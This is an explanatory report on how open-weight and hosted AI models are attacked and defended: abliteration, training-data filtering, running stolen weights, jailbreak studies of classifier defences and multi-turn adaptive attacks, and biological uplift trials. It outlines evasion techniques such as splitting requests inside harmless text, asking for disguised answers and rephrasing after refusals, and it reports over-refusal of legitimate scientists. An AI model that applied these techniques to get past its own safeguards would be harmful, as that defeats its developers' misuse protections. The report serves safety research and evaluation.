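Other attackers may skip training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) shows that abliteration and similar shortcuts can defeat defences designed against fine-tuning. It proposes including abliteration in the safety training, which makes both kinds of attack less successful, but warns that safeguards remain vulnerable if they leave the harmful knowledge in the model.

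### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* tested what happens if a model is never trained on the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained some on the full text and used a list of key terms to remove documents related to biological threats for the others. In a milder version, a classifier also reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase and 9% in the last, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

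The researchers tested the models with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, they did no better than chance. They showed no visible loss on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, with 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still resisted substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training.

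This attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. At an assumed rental price of $5 per chip per hour, that is $170, so the cost of computing power would not stop anyone from training for longer. O'Brien and colleagues are more hopeful that the difficulty of getting good data would hinder attackers. The research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. They also say nobody yet understands how much effort it would take to make a truly dangerous dataset.

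A simpler way to defeat filtering is to supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues themselves make the reasonable reply that a person who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model may add little. This is convincing when one passage contains the whole answer, as in their test, but less so if the user needs the model to combine many papers or work out why an experiment failed, which their test did not cover.

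OpenAI had less success with weaker filtering. It cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such cut. The results may be compatible, since a model can learn a fact from half of the documents that mention it. Casper and colleagues conclude that the success of filtering may depend heavily on how a developer does it.

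It is also unclear how far the results of *Deep Ignorance* apply to frontier models. Its models were small and weak even for their size, and the tests used multiple-choice questions. Larger models may be able to work out missing facts from harmless text. Filtering may also be much harder for hacking than for biology, because the skills for attacking software are closely tied to those for defending it.

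Filtering the training data still has an advantage over every check outside the model if the weights are stolen, because the stolen model also lacks the filtered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted customers. A thief would then also have to steal or replace the database.

### Who could run a stolen trillion-parameter model?

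To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit into the fast memory of the computer's chips. A trillion-parameter model takes 1 terabyte at one byte, or 8 bits, per parameter. Storing each parameter in fewer bits shrinks the weights in proportion:

- At 4 bits, they take 500 gigabytes.
- At about 2.7 bits, they take 340 gigabytes, the size that ModemGuides gives for the smallest published version of one trillion-parameter Kimi model.

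The model also needs some working memory on top of this, and heavy compression can make it less accurate.

Notebookcheck describes an Nvidia machine with 1,440 gigabytes of chip memory, more than enough to hold the 1-terabyte version. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of its published files as 1.56 terabytes, slightly more than that machine's memory.

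Companies that rent out chips disagree about whether a single machine can run Kimi K3. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the rental company Vast.ai, says one machine with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips can. Thunder Compute says no single machine can, and notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. But Moonshot's recommendation is for serving many customers at once, and an attacker may need to serve only one user.

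At the same assumed price of $5 per chip per hour, renting an eight-chip machine costs $40 an hour, or about $29,000 for a month of continuous use. Buying one would probably cost several hundred thousand dollars. A thief might face extra work, because a stolen closed model may depend on its developer's private software, whereas Moonshot publishes its open model in a form that standard software can run.

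A lone actor would struggle with this. The most compressed version can run at home on a computer with at least 350 gigabytes of memory, but such a machine costs thousands of dollars and runs the model slowly. ModemGuides adds that memory became much more expensive in 2026. Most individuals would have to use a smaller model or a copy that someone else hosts.

That second option could be very cheap. Moonshot charges $4 per million tokens of output, or roughly 750,000 words, for one of its trillion-parameter models. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a model's size as a "logistics barrier", which disappears once somebody runs a stripped copy as a service in a country that tolerates it. A lone actor would then need only an account, although the host could see the requests and police could try to shut the service down.

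A criminal group could afford to rent the hardware for weeks or months and might recover the cost by selling access to the model. Removing the refusals from a model of this size would take more skill than running it, but the group could hire someone or wait for others to publish a method. The group's main difficulty would be getting the weights of a well-guarded model.

The cost of running a stolen model is negligible for a state, and so is the budget of several million dollars that Wallace and colleagues assumed for retraining one. A state also has scientists who could supply any knowledge the developer had filtered out. The protections that researchers have built into weights so far would therefore be least effective against states, which are the attackers most able to steal the weights.

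## How hard is it to jailbreak a frontier model?

An attacker who can't steal a model's weights has to use the company's service and get past its safeguards. Estimates of how hard that is differ greatly. In July 2026 one team needed about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for one leading model, but found none for two others. The estimates vary partly because of real differences between companies and partly because of how researchers run their tests.

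### How classifiers work, and what they cost

Refusal training does little on its own against a determined user. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports an automated test in which a Claude model refused only 14% of jailbreak attempts. With two classifiers added, the system refused more than 95%.

The first classifier reads the user's request. The second reads the answer as the model writes it and updates its score with every token, so it can cut an answer off halfway. Each can catch some attacks that the other misses. A user may disguise a question well enough to fool the first classifier, but the answer still has to contain the dangerous information. If the user also asks for the answer in disguise, the first classifier may spot that instruction.

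Sharma and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, trained the classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of what users may and may not ask about. Users may ask for an explanation of school chemistry, for example, but not for help scaling up production of a restricted chemical. A model without safety training wrote examples of permitted and forbidden questions, with answers. The researchers then had these translated, reworded and combined with known jailbreaks, and added a large stock of harmless text. If a new danger appears, the company can amend the list and generate new examples, which is much quicker than collecting real ones.

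The classifiers are language models too, and running them increased the computation needed for each answer by 23.7%. They also raised the share of ordinary Claude traffic that the system refused by 0.38 percentage points. On a service with 10 million requests a day, that would be 38,000 more refusals a day, presumably most of them affecting people with honest purposes. A company can reduce these refusals by making the classifiers less strict, but then more attacks get through.

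A strict classifier may block the people it is most important to help. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

### Three thousand hours of attacks

Before building that version, Sharma and colleagues had people attack a prototype. They invited 405 participants, including experienced jailbreakers, through the bug-bounty company HackerOne and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants had to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

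The prize was for a universal jailbreak because the researchers were mainly worried about people without training. These people can't tell whether a scientific answer is right, so they need a technique that reliably produces detailed answers.

The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, by a cautious estimate from usage logs. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got answers to more than six with roughly the same detail. One report looked like a success at first, but its author had benefited from a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier was triggered.

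Willison was disappointed that the goal was a universal jailbreak, and argued that a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. He has a point, because a trained biologist who is stuck on two steps doesn't need a jailbreak that works on every question. The result is therefore most reassuring about novices.

The prototype also refused many more ordinary requests than later versions did. The human test therefore showed that a very strict system can resist jailbreaks, but the paper's evidence for the more practical version came from automated attacks.

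The Decoder reported that someone passed all eight levels of a public jailbreaking demonstration in February 2025 within six days, after participants had together put in around 3,700 hours and sent 300,000 messages. That person used more than one technique, but another participant found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on every level, before the demonstration ended.

### A cheaper system that is harder to break

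Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's next version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Further testing of the old design had exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a request into pieces and scatter them through harmless text. They could also get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that never saw the question.

The researchers' solution was a classifier that reads the question and answer together. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce that, they put a linear probe in front of it, which is a simple calculation on the signals inside the model as it writes. The model already computes those signals, so the probe adds almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

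The table compares four systems from the paper. An attack counts as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious breaches | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, question and answer read separately | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
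| Question and answer read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| The same, with a smaller classifier in front | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe in front | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the saving in computing. In 2025, the old design added about a quarter to the computing needed for an answer, while the final system adds less than 1%. That removes most of the commercial excuse for running a model without classifiers.

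The drop in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is even weaker, because it rests on a single breach. If the final system were as easy to break as the old design, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious breaches on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of one or none, assuming the attempts were independent. The four systems also guarded different Claude models, although the earlier research suggests that the classifiers matter more than the model behind them.

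The time attackers needed is easier to interpret. Participants found four universal jailbreaks for the old design and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one, after 100 hours, for the version that read the question and answer together. They found none for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, though they did find one serious, non-universal breach, which took 30 hours.

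However, bounty hunters may not be the best attackers. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with automated tools and a lot of effort. Such experts could also break the final system. So a skilled person who could once break Claude's classifiers in a few days of work now probably needs to spend longer or be much better equipped.

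### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

Anthropic ran those tests on its own product. In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

Researchers assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can combine in more than 100 million ways. A computer put together 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced jailbreaker designed another 500.

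The researchers wrote 72 harmful requests for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Half were technical requests with little or no honest use, and half were openly malicious. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so each attack first had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on half of another 24. The researchers ran the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 requests and counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of them.

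| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Experience made a large difference against the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. But the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively and didn't find new ones.

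The $58 figure is an average, calculated by dividing the money spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The report also estimates the cost for an attacker who works on a single domain and stops at the first confirmed success. On Grok 4.5, that cost is between $102 and $206 in the domains where the search succeeded. The estimate for hacking is $206, while FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24. The models rank in the same order whichever method is used, so the ranking is more reliable than any single price. All the prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

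If Claude refuses to help an attacker, they can try Grok, so Fable 5's strong safeguards matter most for harmful tasks that it can do and the easily jailbroken models can't.

Timm and colleagues think the weaker companies could close most of the gap with methods their competitors have already described publicly. They credit the two strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Newer models aren't always harder to jailbreak. Random search found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in its predecessor, Grok 4.3. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) also found that the same kinds of attack succeeded about three times as often against Anthropic's Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

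The search found no universal jailbreak for biology, the most feared kind of misuse, on any of the four models, including Grok 4.5, but the automated grader may have missed one. When FAR.AI staff checked its work by hand, they found that it had missed a third of the harmful biology answers. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed.

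The same procedure found ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, so that bar can be cleared. The grader's error rate probably varies between jailbreaks, and the estimate comes from only 60 answers. Even so, the zeros for biology are weaker evidence than the zeros for hacking, where the grader missed about 11%.

### What 1,500 failures can prove

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 attacks. How much that proves depends on how the researchers chose them. Suppose that a share *p* of all possible attacks would work on a model. The chance that *n* attacks, drawn independently, all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no success:

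- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*.
- For *n* = 1,500, *p* is about 0.2%.
- For *n* = 1,000, *p* is about 0.3%.

The safer upper limit on the success rate is the 0.3% from the random attacks alone, because the 500 expert attacks were not independent. One person designed them and kept reusing favourite building blocks, so if one failed, the next was likely to fail too. If all 1,500 attacks had been independent, we could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.2% of attacks work.

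Even if only 0.3% of 100 million possible combinations worked, there would be 300,000 working attacks. Many would be near copies of one another, but an attacker needs only one. The $14,200 figure comes from similar reasoning, and nobody actually spent that sum trying to break Fable 5. It is an estimate of the least an attacker would have to spend, on average, to find a universal jailbreak by this method if one exists.

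The calculation also covers only attacks that someone could build from this toolkit. FAR.AI fixed each attack in advance and left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's refusals, because they cost too much to run on this scale. Timm and colleagues say that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards the month before.

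### When the attacker can adapt

A real attacker who meets a refusal will usually rephrase the question and try again. The technology company Cisco tested 15 closed models from five developers, first with single messages and then with conversations in which the attacker could build on earlier answers. The attack success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

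Multi-turn attacks succeeded most often against Grok 4.1 Fast, at a rate of 88%, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Switching on its reasoning mode cut the rate roughly in half. Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than in single messages, and one of them had the lowest rate of all, at about 8%. These percentages are for an earlier generation of models than the four that FAR.AI tested.

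Cisco later got biological-weapons information out of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Constantin. The result is striking because these systems have special biological safeguards, but it doesn't show that the information was hard to find elsewhere or good enough to use.

Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested whether a machine could adapt the attacks. An open-weight model with its refusals removed used 7,826 harmful requests to attack Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and, in a later round, Fable 5.1. Five AI models from different companies judged the answers, and an attack counted as a success only if at least four rated the answer harmful.

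| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that learns from each refusal | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The bottom row helps to explain FAR.AI's zeros, though FAR.AI's combinations were more elaborate than these disguises. Attacks fixed in advance hardly work on Claude any more. A test that uses only such attacks can expose a weakly defended model, but it shows little about how well Fable 5 would resist someone who learns from its refusals.

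Successful searches usually took only one or two steps. But most of Franco's ten categories, such as insults, copyright and bad financial advice, are far from catastrophic. In cybersecurity, the category closest to this report's subject, the two methods tested on all three models succeeded in 0.28% of attempts on Fable 5, compared with 9.24% on Opus 4.8. No request to develop an exploit succeeded on either Fable model.

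Fable 5 also returned an empty reply to 44% of the attempts. Counting only the attempts it answered, the adaptive search succeeded almost as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, so Franco attributes much of Fable 5's lead to the empty replies. An empty reply is still a good outcome for a company trying to prevent misuse, but honest users are worse off if they get empty replies too.

The weakness to persistence seems to extend beyond these two studies. In its tracker, the safety company Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

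### Why the results differ

These results seem to conflict largely because the teams counted different things. Cisco and Franco counted single successes, while Anthropic and FAR.AI looked for one technique that gets past a model's refusals across most of a subject. Fable 5 can therefore answer a few harmful requests in a hundred even if it has no universal jailbreak that FAR.AI's method could find.

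A low success rate per attempt may still be enough for a patient attacker. If each attempt independently has a one in 20 chance of working, an attacker who needs ten answers would make about 200 attempts on average. In practice, some requests might never work. If they do work, the main protection is the company noticing the 190 failures and closing the account. The success rates above leave out this kind of detection, so they may overstate what an attacker could do before being caught.

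Measured jailbreak rates also depend heavily on how answers are judged. In Franco's study, one of the five judges called 20% of the candidate answers harmful, while the other four called 58% to 67% harmful. Requiring all five to agree would have lowered Fable 5's overall rate from 2.7% to 0.8%.

A jailbroken model's answer can look harmful but be inaccurate. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were accurate. Anthropic's researchers compared the amount of detail in answers with that in an unguarded model's, which is a closer measure of usefulness but doesn't prove it. Jailbreaking can also make a model less competent, an effect known as the jailbreak tax. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions, its score fell from 74% to 32% under one jailbreak and to 49% under another.

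That tax may not last. Timm and colleagues cite newer research that found it disappears as models become more capable, and they warn developers not to rely on it. None of these tests measured whether a correct biological answer would help an attacker.

Safeguards also differ from test to test. Anthropic's red-teamers attacked a model with its classifiers on. Franco's study doesn't model the full set of protections on a commercial service, such as output filters and monitoring, which according to the study would lower the real success rate. Changing the reasoning setting on Grok 4.1 Fast shifted Cisco's result by almost 45 percentage points, so a buyer can't judge a model's safety from its name alone.

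There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI. Britain's AI Security Institute has proposed principles for such tests in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Until developers adopt these or similar principles, a company can truthfully quote whichever measure makes its model look best.

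Every result also goes out of date quickly, because companies keep changing their safeguards. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report a jailbreak to the company that could fix it. A secret jailbreak keeps working until the company finds it independently or happens to block it with another change.

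## Would an unguarded model help someone start a pandemic?

Someone who jailbreaks a model or obtains its weights still has to use its answers to cause an outbreak. Researchers have tested what models know about viruses, how well people plan with a model's help and, in one large trial, whether models make novices better at laboratory work. The models look less dangerous in tests that are closer to physical work.

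### From intention to outbreak

An attacker has to choose a pathogen and a plan, obtain materials and equipment, produce a working pathogen and release it. The disease then has to spread faster than health authorities can contain it. At each stage, the attempt could fail, or suppliers or the police could notice it.

A model helps most with planning and computer work. It can summarise papers, explain unfamiliar terms and suggest why an experiment failed. It can't supply materials or keep a user's cell samples free of contamination. Biologists pick up much of their skill by practising and watching others, and researchers call this kind of skill tacit knowledge because it is hard to write down.

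Only a pathogen that spreads from person to person can start a pandemic. Ricin is a poison and can't spread, and anthrax almost never passes between people. The death toll from either depends on how much the attacker makes and distributes, whereas a contagious virus multiplies on its own. News reports often call both poisons and viruses "bioweapons", which makes some chatbot answers seem more useful for starting a pandemic than they are.

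The usual historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s. It had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with science degrees, yet nobody is known to have died from these attempts. The cult did make sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

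Sceptics of biological uplift conclude that money and book knowledge aren't enough, because the cult had both and still couldn't make an effective biological weapon. Others point to the cult's basic mistakes, such as using a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. They think it lacked a competent adviser, and that a similar group could now consult a model without revealing its plans to an outsider. But good advice wouldn't have given the cult a dangerous strain, or made an impatient, secretive organisation work better. One case can't settle the argument, and neither of the cult's biological weapons could have caused a pandemic.

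### What the models know

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks about practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as why an experiment has gone wrong. When its creators published it in April 2025, virologists answering questions in their own specialities averaged about 22%, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. The model also matched the best of five teams of virologists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most of the biologists and forecasters the institute had surveyed didn't expect a model to do this until after 2030.

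Newer models also score well above human experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places a model called Beam among the highest scorers on the 107 questions that don't need images. Experts scored 21.1% on those questions.

The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, so a high score doesn't show that a novice would know what to ask.

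Models seem to help novices a lot with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites a study with eight sets of digital tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

### Planning an attack on paper

In an early exercise that helped start the debate, chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and outlined how someone could make them, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The exercise didn't show how far the participants would have got with a search engine.

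Later studies compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had the internet alone. In a 2024 RAND study, teams playing attackers planned a biological attack, and expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. OpenAI ran a trial the same year with 50 biology experts and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

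Anthropic found a larger effect in 2025. People who wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as with the internet alone. The three trials used different tasks and scoring, so they can't show how fast the risk is growing. But citing the 2024 results as if they described current models would be a mistake.

Private tests have also alarmed specialists. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (The Star, 2026) reports that an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a model before its release, and that the model gave him instructions for planning a massacre. According to GNET, developers responded to such reports by saying that many of the tests had used older models and that the answers wouldn't "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm. Experts found technical errors in one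 of the longest answers.

An expert like Relman can judge whether a plan is plausible, but he can't tell from reading it whether a beginner could carry it out.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of that question. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They had eight weeks of daily four-hour sessions to complete five tasks.

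Three core tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The participants made a virus that isn't known to cause disease. They got goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included useless ones.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial came close to testing what an unguarded model could offer at the time.

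Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be chance. The models seemed to help people get further before they failed. A larger share of the group with models completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. 68.8% of that group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also finished this task about six days sooner.

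Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that having a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

The models gave the novices usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong sequences and supplies for assembling DNA. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

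The trial's researchers had expected growing cells to be hard for anyone without a teacher, yet more than half of the group without models managed it. This suggests that the need for tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many sceptics assume, at least for this task, but the internet had already lowered that barrier.

### What a null result can show about newer models

Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a jump in completion from 18.8% to 40.4%. Actual completion rates were much lower, and they calculate that this left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing models' refusals, also criticizes the trial's limited ability to detect a real effect.

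Even so, the trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models on novices. One of the models available was o3, which had matched the best team of virologists on the VCT, so a strong test score doesn't guarantee useful help, and a higher VCT score for a 2026 model is not enough to show that it would help a beginner.

The trial can't show that 2026 models are equally unhelpful. Participants got GPT-5 only on day 28 and never had the stronger models released since. One of their main problems was wrong information about DNA, which a better model may get right. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

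The trial didn't include trained scientists, who can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it doesn't show how many novices could have managed the whole process alone.

The result surprised most forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the result came out, including virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median guess was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the furthest off, with guesses of 30% and 40%, so expertise in the science doesn't seem to help much in predicting what beginners can do.

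### What developers say about their own models

OpenAI warned in July 2025 that its ChatGPT Agent could help novices create biological threats (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). The company also rated GPT-5 as high-risk internally that summer but lowered the rating in the autumn, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

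Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Its classifiers mainly serve to keep novices from making known weapons.

In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer give that assurance for its current models, so it gave Claude Fable 5 stronger safeguards covering a wide range of biology.

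Anthropic went further in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Both judgements can be true if the model mainly speeds up skilled people's work on known weapons.

If Anthropic is right, even a thief who already employs scientists could gain a good deal from stolen weights. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and few outsiders can repeat the tests on a model without its safeguards. The assessment is also about what the model could do for an attacker, and Anthropic doesn't claim that anyone has built a weapon with it.

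### What people have actually asked for

According to a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, writes that experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some answers "deadly accurate". The instructions were at the level of a high-school student. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons.

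According to *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, a Romanian summary of the investigation, one person asked how to make ricin and then reportedly mentioned wanting to kill their parents. Other questions were about spreading pathogens through the air or making a virus resist vaccines. The newspaper couldn't tell whether people were trying to make weapons or only testing the chatbot's limits.

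OpenAI banned the users but didn't tell the police. The company's rule is to report conversations that reveal an imminent and credible risk of harm, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. US law generally doesn't require AI companies to report such requests. Users had sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok.

By contrast, the five biological cases in Anthropic's September report involved working scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries.

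In one case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. One scientist asked it for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests. The platform's developer then used more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the developer was back within days.

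Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher had to use Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these weaker models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

Stronger models did help in other cases. Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two projects on toxins went ahead with little interference, because the classifiers focus on known weapons and many drugs come from toxins.

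Anthropic also checked 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company takes the cases as evidence that some states' scientists want to use American models for research with possible military applications, but it doesn't claim that Claude is creating imminent biological threats.

Neither set of cases shows that a model has enabled an attack. Some of the ChatGPT users seem to have wanted to hurt people, but the published accounts don't show that they made a biological weapon. The scientists in Anthropic's cases had the skill, and some probably had laboratory samples of dangerous viruses, but their intentions are unknown. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called the situation "incredibly nuanced" in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked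 possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

### Where sceptics and worried experts disagree

Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots, though he expects that to change as models improve and spread. GNET quotes experts who say that a chatbot alone doesn't make a complex biological weapon easy to produce. The laboratory trial supports them, but only for novices using 2025 models.

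Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has advised Anthropic and OpenAI, worries that chatbots combine scientific guidance with strategic planning. In Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, he argues that companies should restrict much more biological information to approved users. Other specialists in the article think chatbots could be especially dangerous when used by trained scientists.

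The sceptics' best evidence is about beginners and the strongest recent warnings are about experts, so both could be right. A trained scientist already has the laboratory skills that a model can't supply, and may lack only some knowledge or time. But there are far fewer trained scientists than beginners, and very few have tried to cause mass deaths. Nobody has published a trial measuring how much a 2026 model would help a skilled team with dangerous work, and such a trial would be hard to run safely.

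### Checking orders for DNA

Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA, which companies make to order. Checking those orders still works as a defence after a model's weights leak.

Most of these companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, as Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* explains. Members check whether an ordered sequence could be dangerous and whether anything about the customer is concerning. But membership is voluntary, rules differ between countries, and the checks produce many false alarms, which are expensive for people to review. A company also can't see what a customer has ordered elsewhere.

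The United States has screening rules for federally funded research, but none that bind every private supplier, according to the Belfer Center. Current checks compare orders with lists of known dangers. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls these checks uneven and proposes a standard system that uses AI.

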